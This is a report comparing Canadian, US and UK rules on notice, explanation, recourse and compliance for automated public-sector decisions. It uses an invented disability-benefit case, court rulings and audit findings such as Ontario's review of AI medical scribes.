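A serious objection to the safeguards is that, like other forms of recourse, they leave it to the person affected to challenge a decision. The ICO warns that people with precarious finances, people with certain disabilities, and children may be less able to do so. It adds that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. Human involvement before the decision protects people who would never complain, provided that the reviewer reads the file.

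The safeguards also depend on the organisation recognising that its decisions are solely automated. Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment work had not recognised this. A department that makes the same mistake will not tell claimants that they can ask for human intervention, because it will believe that a person has already made the decision. An ATRS record might not reveal the mistake, since the department could sincerely write that officers review every case.

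The Secretary of State can also change the test by making regulations under Article 22D, which can state that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve the regulations. They could give departments the certainty they lack, for example by stating that approving a decision based on a score alone does not count as meaningful involvement. But a minister could also declare a brief check sufficient, and claimants whose officers had done no more than that would lose their rights under Article 22C.

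## What must affected people be told, and how can they challenge a decision?

UK data protection law lets people demand human intervention after a significant decision, but only if it was solely automated. The Canadian and US rules on informing people and handling challenges also apply when an official took part in the decision. Canadian departments must explain a refusal to the person refused, except at the lowest impact level. OMB no longer requires US agencies to tell people that AI contributed to an adverse decision, but it kept the provisions for human review and appeal. Claimants who go to court over a breach of these rules must usually rely on older law.

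### Notice before a decision in Canada

In Canada, departments give notice through a general statement that a decision involves an automated system. They provide it online, in person, by mail or by telephone, wherever people use the service. They don't notify each person individually, so a claimant might see only a line on the application form.

The June 2025 amendments aimed partly to make systems and their impacts more transparent, according to the Government of Canada. The table compares the 2023 text with the wording the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in November 2024, which is only an approximate guide to the duties now in force.

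| Duty | 2023 text | Wording proposed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, Level I | None | Notice through every service channel |
| Notice, Level II | Notice through every service channel | The same |
| Notice, Levels III and IV | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | Notice that also directs people to the published explanation |
| Published explanation | General description of how the system contributes to decisions | Fuller description of how the system works |
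| Individual explanation, Level I | None | None |
| Individual explanation, Levels II to IV | With any refusal of a benefit or service, or any regulatory action | The same, with more on how officers used the output |
| Recourse, all levels | Provide any options that apply | Tell people their options, and make sure these are timely, effective and easy to access |

A proposed change to the wording of the notice could mean that notice is required in more cases. Under the 2023 text, the notice had to state that a system would undertake the decision "in whole or in part". The proposed notice covers decisions "made or assisted" by a system. The officer in the disability case looked at a score and refused the claim himself, so a department could have argued under the 2023 text that he undertook the whole decision and that no notice was due. That argument would be hard to make under the proposed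 wording.

Neither version of the directive gives people who read the notice a right to ask that an officer decide without the score.

### The published explanation and the individual one

The published explanation describes the system in general. Under the proposal, it must cover:

- the system's role in the decision;
- the input data, where it comes from and how the department collects it;
- the criteria for evaluating the data, and the operations that process it;
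- the results of any reviews or audits;
- the output, and what a reader needs to know to interpret it;
- the principal factors behind a decision.

The department must put this on a website where people can find it, link to it from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and include recourse options where appropriate.

From Level II upwards, a person whom the department refuses must also receive an explanation of that particular refusal. The same applies to someone facing a regulatory action, such as the loss of a licence. Under the proposal, this individual explanation must contain:

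- the reason or justification for the decision;
- a clear account of how the system reached its output;
- the principal factors that led to the output, such as a description of the decision tree, the scoring or the weights;
- how human officers used the output.

The department should also send a link to the published explanation.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already required an individual explanation in 2023. The explanation had to cover the system's role, the training and client data, the criteria, the output, and a justification with the principal factors. The proposal no longer mentions training data, which is a loss for a claimant who suspects that the system learned from biased decisions. But it adds how officers used the output, which may be the most useful item when a tool only advises. The department has to find out what the officer did with the output, so a standard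 paragraph about the software would not meet this requirement.

A proper explanation in the disability case might include three facts: the tool scored the claim 28 out of 100, an eight-month gap in hospital appointments lowered the score, and the officer relied on the score without weighing the doctor's letter. A department would be reluctant to send that, and an officer who skimmed the file is more likely to write, perhaps sincerely, that he considered the score along with all the evidence. The claimant would still learn about the gap in appointments, which is the fact she needs in order to respond.

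It is less clear how much detail an explanation needs to be "meaningful". In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies pointed out that the directive did not define the term. They were Secretariat staff writing for a consultation in about 2022, and their paper did not represent the government's official view. It distinguishes explainability, which concerns techniques for approximating how a model produces an output, from interpretability, which concerns how far people can communicate and understand that process. A department could list the 40 variables that lowered a claimant's score, and she might still not know what to put in her appeal. Officers also find it harder to give an explanation they understand themselves when the model is more complex.

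According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the mitigation questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) also cover reasons generated by the system. These reasons are quick to produce and consistent, and they can be exact when the system uses a simple formula. They cannot explain what an officer thought of the system's score, so a department that relied on them alone would omit the officer's part in a refusal.

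The duty to explain an individual decision has awkward limits. At Level I, the directive gives a refused client only the published explanation, although procedural fairness may separately require reasons. The duty also applies only to denials and regulatory actions. A claimant who receives a smaller award than she asked for may not count as having been denied a benefit. An applicant whose file a sorting tool sent to a slower queue would not count either, even if he lost a job because of the delay.

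In *Claim Summary Tool*, Veterans Affairs Canada tells the public about an AI tool that organises the documents in a disability-benefit application and highlights key details. The department says employees always review the information and make the final decision. A veteran whose claim was refused would need more specific information, such as whether the summary left out a specialist's report and whether the officer opened the original. The proposed Canadian wording would cover at least the second point for a system at Level II or above.

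Canada, by contrast, proposed in 2024 to end departments' duty to release source code. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, that duty covered custom code that the government owned, except code that processed highly classified data or that access-to-information law would protect. Few claimants could use the code themselves, but a university researcher or a legal clinic could have tested it on behalf of many of them. The proposal keeps the government's right to access and test proprietary systems for an audit, an investigation or a court case. A claimant who wanted the results would have to persuade a court or tribunal to order the government to disclose them.

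### Recourse in Canada

Canada's directive requires departments to tell people what recourse they have, whatever the decision's impact level. The 2023 version required nothing more on recourse, so a department with a slow or confusing appeals process could comply by describing it accurately.

The proposed wording would require the options for challenging a decision to be timely, effective and easy to access. It sets no deadline, does not define "effective" and does not say who should review the case. A department could give the file to another officer who sees the same score at the top of the screen, and the score might influence the second refusal as much as it did the first.

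Other law often sets out how to challenge a decision. If the claim in the invented case were for the Canada Pension Plan disability benefit, the claimant would have 90 days to ask for a reconsideration by staff who took no part in the original decision. She could then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal, which is independent of the department. The directive adds no stage to this process, but it gives her an explanation, from which she can learn that the gap in treatment is the point to contest.

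### What US agencies must tell people, and what OMB removed

Under M-24-10, OMB required agencies to give reasonable and timely notice, before a decision, to people who used a service that relied on rights-impacting AI and were likely to be affected by it. If the AI led to an adverse decision, such as the denial of a benefit, the agency had to notify the person affected and tell them how to contact the agency and, where applicable, about their right to appeal. OMB did not create a general duty to explain the AI's reasoning, but agencies still had to meet any existing duties to explain their decisions.

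M-24-10 also required agencies, where practicable, to provide human consideration and a possible remedy to people who wanted to contest the AI's effects on them. An agency could use an existing appeals process or set up a new one. If it could not offer an appeal, it had to find another form of human oversight, an alternative that Canada's recourse duty does not include.

The opt-out, the most unusual of these protections, let people choose a human alternative to the AI where practicable. The agency had to make the choice prominent and accessible. OMB excluded AI used only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crime. A Chief AI Officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or impose undue hardship on the agency.

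An opt-out would leave the claimant with a difficult choice. She would have to decide, before knowing the outcome, whether a formula or an officer was more likely to treat her well, and the wait for an officer might be months longer. An opt-out is probably most valuable to people who already know their circumstances are unusual. The claimant with the eight-month gap did not know it would count against her, so she might well have stayed with the tool.

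In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21 has no equivalent of the individual notice or general opt-out in its predecessor, M-24-10. OMB kept human review and appeal, but each agency judges when they are appropriate. Under the memo, a remedy should not place unnecessary burdens on the people who use it.

The duty now covers all high-impact AI, but for people claiming benefits, the loss of notice matters more than this wider coverage. A claimant who does not know that software was used will probably argue that her illness is serious, when the real problem is that a formula processed her appointment history incorrectly. The reviewer may not think to check for that error either.

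### What existing US procedures still provide

M-25-21 does not replace other law, so notices and appeals that Congress requires still apply. For example, the Social Security Act requires an unfavourable disability decision to discuss the evidence and state the reasons in understandable language. The claimant generally has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by someone who did not make the first decision. After that, she can seek a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a review by the agency's Appeals Council, and finally a ruling from a federal court.

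These protections are stronger than anything in the OMB memoranda. An administrative law judge can hear the claimant in person and look at the doctor's letter afresh. But the statute governing the notice does not specifically require the agency to disclose that software produced a score. M-24-10 added that requirement, and the agency could easily include the disclosure in a letter it already had to send.

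People depend more on OMB's rules when a programme's own appeals process is weak. Those rules let an agency "extend or adapt" an existing process to cover AI-enabled decisions. Neither memorandum requires the reviewer to be independent of the original decision or to examine the file without seeing the score, so an agency could comply by sending a complaint back to the office that refused the claim.

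### The refused benefit claim in Canada and the United States

This example assumes that the disability tool learned its formula from past claims, that it is at Level III in Canada, and that its score was a principal basis for the refusal in the United States. The table shows how each set of rules applies to the claimant, using the 2024 proposal for Canada.

| Question | Canada | US, M-24-10 | US, M-25-21 |
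|---|---|---|---|
| What does she learn before the decision? | A system assists with decisions, and there is a published explanation of it | The agency uses AI in the service, and she may be able to opt out | Nothing specific to AI under the minimum practices |
| What does she learn with the refusal? | The reasons, the main factors in her score, and how the officer used it | AI contributed to the refusal, with a contact point and any appeal rights | Whatever other law requires |
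| Who looks at the case again? | Whoever the benefit's existing recourse process provides | A person, through an existing or new process, where practicable | A person, through an existing or adapted process, when appropriate |

An Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) record would add a public description of how a UK department used such a tool and how people could appeal, but it would not include the claimant's own score or the reason for it.

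The Canadian rules would help the claimant most, because she would learn about the gap in her medical treatment when her claim was refused and could respond with a single letter from her doctor. She would still get an individual explanation if the 15% mitigation credit moved the tool from Level III to Level II, since both levels require one. If the department scored the tool at Level I, she would have to work out from a general web page why her claim failed.

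Under M-25-21, her options for appeal depend on agency decisions that she may never hear about. If the agency had waived the appeal requirement, or had concluded that the score was not a principal basis for refusals, she would have only the appeal rights that other laws provide. The agency must normally publish a summary of a waiver or determination, but she would look for one only if she already suspected that AI was involved.

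### What happens to a body that breaks the rules

Canada treats a breach of the directive mainly as a matter between a department and the Treasury Board. The consequences can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board considers appropriate, and a general compliance framework ranks them by severity. Bitar and colleagues write that a minor breach might lead to training, education or collaboration, while a severe one could bring financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive when they wrote, about three years after it took effect.

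The 2024 proposal would remove the directive's section on consequences. This may change little in law, because the framework also applies to the Treasury Board's other mandatory instruments, but it would make the penalties less visible to the officials they are meant to deter. The proposal also provides for a fairly mild form of enforcement, in which the Chief Information Officer of Canada would monitor how departments carry out the policy and recommend actions to them.

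None of these consequences directly helps the claimant. The Treasury Board could discipline an official for launching a tool without an assessment, but the refusal of her claim would stand until she won an appeal or the department reconsidered it.

OMB states in a footnote that M-25-21 gives the public no rights. The footnote is mainly about severability, or keeping the rest of the memorandum in effect if a court blocks one provision. OMB therefore expected that the memorandum might be challenged in court, but did not intend it to give people grounds to sue. M-24-10 had a similar footnote, so individuals could not enforce its stronger 2024 notice and opt-out rules either. An agency that ignores the minimum practices answers to OMB, its inspector general and Congress.

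The UK standard has no specific penalty for a department that fails to publish a record. Pressure to publish comes from the centre of government, from questions during spending approval, and from journalists or campaigners, who can notice a missing record only if they learn about the tool some other way. However, if a body breaches the data protection articles on automated decisions, the privacy regulator can investigate and fine it.

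A claimant may be able to use an instrument as part of a wider argument even if it creates no rights. UK courts expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. Canadian courts recognise legitimate expectations, under which a clear official promise about procedure can oblige a department to follow that procedure, but not to reach a particular result. A claimant could argue that the directive promises her an explanation. If she won, she would probably get the explanation and a fresh decision, but not necessarily the benefit.

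### How courts have treated automation

The best-known Canadian ruling is the Federal Court's 2023 decision in *Haghshenas v Canada*. An Iranian applicant challenged the refusal of his work permit, partly because the immigration department had used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays application information for officers to process. He argued that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until the department explained how the tool affected outcomes. The department says Chinook does not use AI and has no built-in decision-making algorithm.

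Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. In his view, the court had to decide from the record whether the decision was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. To do otherwise would "elevate process over substance". He relied on *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 ruling on how courts review administrative decisions, and did not base his conclusion on the directive.

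Judges have mostly responded similarly to later applicants who raised Chinook, generally finding that use of the tool is not enough by itself to show unfairness. They have expected applicants to identify a defect in the reasons or the procedure, which is difficult for applicants who cannot see what the officer saw on the screen.

Brown's approach has practical merits. Courts review decisions, and a judge who had to assess every piece of software behind a refusal would need evidence that few applicants could afford. A court can also reach the right result without discussing the technology. Under *Vavilov*, a decision may be unreasonable if the official fails to deal with a central argument or important evidence, so the disability claimant could win on the ground that the refusal ignored her doctor's letter.

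The weakness is that written reasons can be better than the review behind them. An officer who relied on the score could still write two sensible sentences about the letter, and the refusal might then survive a challenge. Automation bias affects what an officer notices and how much weight he gives it, which the written reasons may not reveal. In *Haghshenas*, the court treated the officer's final decision as a reason to disregard the software, whereas the directive applies even to tools that only assist.

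The Federal Court was more demanding in *Barre v Canada* (2022), which concerned how evidence had been produced. A tribunal had taken refugee status away from two women from Somalia after the border agency matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected that the agency had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, but the government refused to disclose its method. Justice Avvy Go found that the tribunal had been wrong to accept that refusal so readily, and sent the case back. She based her ruling on fairness and the tribunal's reasoning, again not on the directive.

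The two cases can be reconciled. In *Barre*, the photo match was the main evidence against the women, and they could not answer it without knowing where it came from. In *Haghshenas*, the judge believed that the application itself was enough to support the officer's reasons. If an officer cites a score of 28 as evidence that a claimant is not disabled, *Barre* supports the claimant's demand to know how the department produced it. If the officer leaves the score out of the reasons, *Haghshenas* makes that demand much harder to justify.

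American courts have applied the constitutional guarantee of due process to automated decisions. It requires fair procedures before the government takes away certain interests. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities challenged a tool that Idaho used to set their Medicaid budgets for care. A federal appeals court upheld an order against the state in 2015 because its notices did not adequately explain why budgets had fallen. The following year, the trial court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The case involved a state system and predates the OMB memoranda, but due process also binds federal agencies. It gives claimants who lose an existing benefit stronger grounds for a challenge than M-25-21 does, though its protection for first-time applicants is less settled.

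In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the UK Court of Appeal found it irrational for the government to leave unsolved a problem in the largely automated calculation of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Four single mothers had lost money because their monthly paydays sometimes fell twice in one assessment period, which the calculation treated as a sudden rise in income. The government argued that exceptions would disrupt an automated system. The judges were able to examine the system's design because the error came from a fixed rule that anyone could inspect. A claimant would struggle to show a similar flaw in a decision based on a complex score.

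### The case for and against internal rules

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the limits of Canada's approach in *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision-Making* (2021). She recognises that the directive builds principles of administrative law into systems before they launch, whereas a court could act only after the harm was done. But she is concerned that the government largely polices itself. The directive covers only part of the public sector's decisions, has no independent enforcer, and gives the people it is meant to protect no clear right to enforce it. The 2023 extension to internal services such as hiring narrowed the gap in coverage, but the enforcement problem remains.

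The main argument for internal rules is that governments can revise them quickly. Canada amended its directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025 without a vote in Parliament, while its general AI bill lapsed over the same period. When staff found that departments did not know what a meaningful explanation should contain, the 2023 amendments added criteria within about a year. The directive originally called for a review every six months, but Bitar and colleagues found that this schedule created policy and operational problems. It now calls for one every two years. A statute that fixed the contents of an explanation in 2019 might have worked well for simple formulas but badly for large language models.

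Protections that can be introduced quickly are also easier to remove. OMB introduced individual notice and the opt-out in March 2024 and withdrew both in April 2025, without a vote in Congress on either change. A claimant whose rights depend on a memorandum can lose them while an application is pending.

A government could avoid much of this by dividing the rules between legislation and directives. Legislation could guarantee notice, reasons and a review by someone independent of the first decision, since the need for these changes little with technology. Directives could set the questionnaires, training and technical content of explanations, which need regular revision. The UK does something like this, with data protection rights in statute and the ATRS template in policy. However, those rights do not cover a claimant whose officer genuinely reviewed the file but gave a faulty score too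 much weight.

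## How far have Canadian departments complied?

A published Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) shows that a department completed one of its duties for one system. A compliance rate can't be calculated from published AIAs alone, because they don't show how many other systems needed one and never got it. Treasury Board staff found that some departments published their AIAs only after launching the system. Much of the other federal evidence is self-reported by departments. In Ontario, an outside auditor tested AI projects against that province's own rules and found problems that would be easy to miss in a completed form.

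### Counting assessments against systems

Departments publish their AIAs on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. In February 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported only one, from the Treasury Board. Bitar and colleagues' staff paper for the directive's third review counted five in about 2022. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them on immigration systems, according to the World Privacy Forum.

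In November 2025, the government released a much longer list, the AI Register. It contains 409 systems, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), an academic analysis of the register. The 22 AIAs equal about 5% of that number, but this does not show that 5% of systems comply or that 387 are in breach.

The two counts are 15 months apart, and the number of AIAs has probably risen since August 2024. More importantly, many AI systems fall outside the directive because they play no part in an administrative decision, are still in development, or belong to an excluded body. For example, a tool that only helps staff search regulations does not need an AIA.

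The lists also count different things. Some systems with an AIA do not use AI, so they might not belong on the register. One AIA can also cover several tools, such as the immigration department's AIA for its "automation tools" for privately sponsored refugees.

The result depends almost entirely on how many of the 409 systems the directive covers. If it covered 40, and each of the 22 AIAs matched a different one, departments would have assessed 55% of the covered systems. If it covered 150, the share would be about 15%. The totals of 40 and 150 are invented, and calculating the actual share from the register would require deciding whether the directive covers each system.

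The register is also incomplete. The OECD describes it as an early version for gathering feedback, which the government compiled from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A tool that no department had disclosed could therefore be missing from both lists. Such a tool is also more likely than most to lack an AIA, since a department that overlooks one form of disclosure may well overlook others.

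Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool in the court cases described earlier, shows how hard it can be to decide whether the directive covers a tool. It arranges what officers see about an applicant, which may or may not amount to assisting their judgment. Whether Chinook needs an AIA would depend on what it does with the information, when the department built it and how much the department has changed it since. A count of AIAs doesn't show which of the tools without one should have one.

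Even a complete list would not show how well departments did their impact assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* points out that how well these assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. It examines the register using a three-part framework of human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. Only the first part would cover whether the officer in the invented case used his own judgment on the doctor's letter. The other two would cover the office's procedures and the disability tool's formula.

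### Why there were so few at first

Bitar and colleagues offered three explanations for the low early count. The directive applied only to systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020. Many departments then moved staff to the COVID-19 response. And many may not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered.

The third explanation is the worrying one, because a department that doesn't know about the directive won't report that it has broken it. It would also weaken an argument the staff make elsewhere in the same paper, that the small number of AIAs is evidence that departments had been slow to automate administrative decisions. If many departments were unaware of the directive, they may have automated decisions without filing AIAs.

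Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's information technology, found in 2019–20 that about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI. It documented more than 300 projects at various stages. Many of these were probably experiments or had nothing to do with decisions about clients, so the count is no better than the register for estimating how many AIAs are missing.

National Defence was an early test of who had to comply. Research Money reported in 2021 that the department had failed to complete an AIA. Bitar and colleagues describe a recruitment campaign meant to make the federal executive ranks more diverse. Automated systems shortlisted candidates based on behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. They cite a National Defence report on such a campaign.

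The missing AIA was probably for this campaign. If so, National Defence may not have broken the directive, which at the time covered only services to clients outside the government. Bitar and colleagues class recruitment as an internal service, and they treated the episode as a reason to change the directive's scope. The candidates faced the same risk of an unfair rejection whether or not the directive applied.

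The 2023 amendments extended the directive to hiring. According to the Government of Canada's portal, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published an AIA in February 2024 for a proposed pilot with Knockri, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The amendments may have prompted some departments to assess tools that they could previously have ignored, so part of the growth in AIAs after 2023 could come from the directive's wider scope rather than better compliance with the old rule.

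### What the third review found

Bitar and colleagues worked on the directive every day and answered departments' questions about it, so they knew where it was causing problems. But they did not sample systems or check departments' files against each requirement, so their paper is not an audit. The table lists their main findings on practice and what the 2023 amendments changed in response.

| Problem in the rules | What it meant in practice | Change in 2023 |
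|---|---|---|
| The scope left out internal services and used the confusing word "recommend" | Federal employees lacked protection, and some departments thought that tools with a smaller role were exempt | Internal services and assessments about a client are covered |
| No date for publishing an AIA | Some departments published after the system was in use | Publication before launch |
| No duty to publish a peer review, and no date for carrying it out | Outsiders could not see what the experts had concluded, and departments were unsure when to consult them | Publication of the findings before launch |
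| No definition of a "meaningful explanation" | Departments asked the Secretariat for advice case by case | A list of what an explanation must contain |

Algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) published after a system's launch are the clearest evidence that departments fell short of the directive's purpose. Departments used these systems to help make decisions about clients before the government had made the risks public. The staff did not say how many AIAs were late, how late they were, or which departments were responsible. The Secretariat had encouraged departments to publish before launch, but the directive set no date, so departments that published late ignored advice without breaking the rule.

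A department could also comply fully with the peer review requirement by consulting an expert and keeping the report to itself. Bitar and colleagues considered this a missed opportunity, because project leads complete their own AIAs and an outside opinion would help readers judge whether the answers were accurate. They accepted that some reviews deal with trade secrets or classified systems, and proposed publishing a plain-language summary as the minimum. According to the Government of Canada, departments can now meet the requirement by publishing either the complete review or a summary of this kind. Readers can therefore check whether a review exists, though a short summary may leave out the criticism they most need.

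The evidence on explanations is weaker. The staff argued that departments might read "meaningful" differently, so one refused client could receive a full explanation while another received a vague paragraph. The risk is plausible, but they gave no examples of letters to clients. Finding out whether this happened would require collecting refusal letters from several departments and comparing them with the duty to explain.

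The review also found that the directive did not require departments to justify automating a decision. Bitar and colleagues proposed new AIA questions about what need a system would meet, how effective it would be and whether the department had considered doing the work by hand. A later AIA, for the employment insurance workload tool described earlier, includes such questions. The department rated the tool "very effective", an answer that adds no points. Asked how it would keep the tool to its intended purpose, the department began by writing that strict adherence to the Secretariat's guidelines was crucial, according to the Government of Canada's published results. That is a promise to follow the rules, but answering the question requires naming a specific control, such as a limit on who can use the model's output.

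An answer like this counts as complete on the form. Publication helps because readers can see that the answer is thin, but someone still has to read it and object. Peer review was not required here because the tool was at Level I.

The original six-month review schedule also took up much of the Secretariat's capacity. The amendments from the first review alone took more than 18 months to finalise. Its staff wrote that they were likely to be in "review mode" at any point in the year. This left less time to find departments that did not know about the directive, explain it to departments and help them apply it.

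### The immigration department's assessments

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides applications for visas, work permits and permanent residence, has the most published AIAs of any department. In September 2023 an opposition MP, Mr Green, asked every federal department about its AIAs, its purchases of AI services and any breaches of the directive. IRCC's written reply, *CIMM* (2023), lists seven AIAs, whose names are slightly shortened below.

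| System | AIA published | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced analytics for spouses and common-law partners in Canada | August 2021 | Yes |
| Sorting of overseas visitor visa applications | January 2022 | Yes |
| Sorting of visitor record applications | October 2022 | Yes |
| Tools to help process privately sponsored refugee applications | December 2022 | No |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | December 2022 | Yes |
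| Review of simple visa and work permit applications under the Canada-Ukraine emergency measure | January 2023 | No |
| Sorting and positive eligibility decisions for work permits from people in Canada | September 2023 | No |

All seven are at Level II, where the directive does not require a person to make the final decision, although immigration law or the department's own procedures may.

An AIA scores the system as well as the decision, so a tool that only sorts applications may score lower than one that refuses them. This may explain why systems used in decisions on refugees and spouses are only at Level II, even though those decisions can determine whether a family lives together. The reply gives each system's level but not its points, so a reader would have to open each AIA to see whether a system scored well within Level II or was lowered to it by the 15% credit for mitigation.

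The reply does not explain what officers decide in each process, but the names give some indication. The work permit system makes "positive eligibility determinations", which suggests that it can find an applicant eligible and leaves the other applications to officers. Eligibility is only part of the decision, because an applicant must also be admissible to Canada, which involves checks on matters such as criminal records and security. The three sorting systems presumably determine how an application reaches an officer, not what the officer concludes.

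Limiting a system to positive findings protects applicants from an automatic refusal, but is less helpful to those the system does not approve. An officer who knows that an application failed to qualify for the quick route may look at it more sceptically, even if the system did not assess whether to refuse it. To measure this effect, the department could hide the sorting result from some officers and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

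Asked about compliance, the department said nobody had found it or any of its employees in breach of the directive. It also reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in its latest Management Accountability Framework report, part of the Treasury Board's regular assessment of how well departments are run.

This is better evidence than a bare denial, because the Treasury Board sets the framework. But the reply does not give the questions, so readers cannot tell whether a perfect score required the department to publish its AIAs or to prove that they were accurate. The MP had asked whether anyone had *found* a breach, so a department could truthfully answer no whether it had passed a demanding inspection or had never been investigated.

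The reply also omits the launch dates of the seven systems, so it doesn't show whether the department published each AIA in time. It would have been more revealing to request a list of every system that contributes to decisions about applicants, with its launch date and the reason for any missing AIA. Parliament could ask every department for the same information and get a much better idea of how many systems should have been assessed.

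According to the reply, the Immigration and Refugee Board, the independent tribunal that hears refugee claims, had completed no algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) and had bought no AI or automated decision services since March 2019. If it had not built any covered system itself either, it was fully compliant without any AIAs.

The immigration department said it had published more AIAs than any other federal body. This may be because it handles large numbers of similar applications, which gives it more reason than most departments to automate, or because it is more careful about publishing. If other departments use as many covered systems but publish fewer AIAs, the immigration department will look riskier than departments that have disclosed nothing. This could discourage departments from publishing, and journalists and researchers who study only published AIAs may add to the problem by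 concentrating on the department that reported most.

The portal offers only weak evidence on whether departments keep their AIAs up to date, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires. The entry for the overseas visa system dates from January 2022 and was changed in January 2025, which could reflect a new assessment or a corrected keyword. The entries for the refugee tools and the Knockri pilot, which belong to different departments, changed within a day of each other in November 2024. That looks more like routine site maintenance than two reassessments.

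### What an outside audit found in Ontario

The province of Ontario has its own AI Directive. It requires ministries to assess the risks of their AI systems and to choose systems that suppliers have trained and tested on representative data. A ministry that proposes an AI project completes a workbook on how it will comply, and a committee of senior officials reviews it. As with the federal AIA, the people who want the system supply most of the information about it.

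The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports on an audit from January to November 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, examined purchasing records and tested a selection of AI projects from the previous five years against the directive. They focused on the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which leads the province's work on AI. They gave detailed examples but did not publish a pass rate for the projects or estimate how common non-compliance was.

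The most relevant example is the Document Verification Service, which uses facial recognition to confirm people's identity online before they can use government services. Users record a live video of themselves performing an action such as smiling. The ministry expects the service eventually to control access to social assistance and health programmes, so a false rejection could then delay someone's benefit.

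The ministry had two test reports from the supplier. The auditors compared them with the directive and found three problems:

- The 2022 test involved 214 people, a group that the supplier's own report called "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canada's population.
- The 2023 test, of the system's ability to detect fake faces, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.
- The product did not make clear how it reached its decisions, although ministries are supposed to choose systems that can explain their reasoning or their confidence in a result.

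The ministry had not challenged the reports and, at the time of the audit, had no plan to run more representative tests or monitor bias after launch. The first weakness could be found without analysing the software, because it was written in the supplier's report.

A questionnaire could easily miss such a failure. A federal department that had bought the same product, and had to state in its AIA whether it had a process for testing the data for bias, could answer "Yes" in good faith because the supplier had run tests and sent the results. The AIA would show the answer and the points, but not the 214 people. A peer reviewer with access to the test reports might notice the failure, and an auditor who asked for the evidence behind the answer almost certainly would.

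The Auditor General of Ontario also examined whether staff knew how to use AI safely. By August 2025, 1,800 of the province's 55,000 public servants, about 3%, had completed its course on responsible AI. The auditors judged the course comprehensive, but it was optional. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, 244 of which a Microsoft security tool rated as unsafe. The ministry could see which sites staff visited but not whether they had uploaded personal information. Almost all of the staff's use of popular generative AI sites was on sites that the government had not approved. These findings concern data security more than decisions about clients, but they show that daily practice can differ widely from written policy.

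The audit's most alarming results came from AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the clinical note. A professional is supposed to check the note, much as a benefits officer is supposed to check a score or summary. However, scribes are not administrative decision systems, and health providers can choose whether to buy from the approved list.

Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 of the systems that won approval had made mistakes:

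| Mistake in the notes | Approved systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information, such as a referral that nobody had discussed | 9 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

They won approval even though the evaluators found the mistakes, partly because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a company's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A bidder needed 371 of 530 points, with no minimum for accuracy, security or control of bias. It could have scored zero on all three and still earned up to 407 points.

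As with the mitigation credit in the federal AIA, a total score can hide a serious failure on one item. Requiring a minimum score for each important safeguard would prevent this, and the auditor recommended doing so for future AI purchases.

Doctors were expected to catch the remaining errors. OntarioMD, which supports doctors in using digital tools, told them to review each note manually, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended making confirmation mandatory. This would record who had taken responsibility for a note, but it would not show that the doctor had read it, since a doctor at the end of a long clinic could confirm a note in a second. A stronger check would compare a sample of confirmed notes with recordings of the appointments, if patients had agreed to that.

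The ministry also had not yet decided who would track AI projects after the committee endorsed them, or how or when, although the province's process included this step. A project could therefore depart from the plan the committee had seen, and no one would be responsible for noticing.

The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. It reported that it had since blocked high-risk AI websites and that the identity service now had a phased launch, tests with diverse users and alternatives such as in-person service. Supply Ontario agreed to require evidence of bias testing and to set minimum scores. It refused to give security, accuracy and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It promised only to work with suppliers on whether the confirmation by doctors was feasible. The auditor has not verified the ministry's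 account of its progress, but plans to examine it in a follow-up after two years.

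## How far have US agencies complied?

Federal agencies' public AI use case inventories show which of several safeguards an agency reports having for each tool. According to these inventories, agencies needed extensions for most of the uses that had to comply by December 2024. At the next deadline, in April 2026, some agencies reported full compliance, some changed their tools' labels, and several large departments published nothing new. Nearly all of these entries are self-reported, and auditors have found the inventories unreliable.

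### The December 2024 deadline

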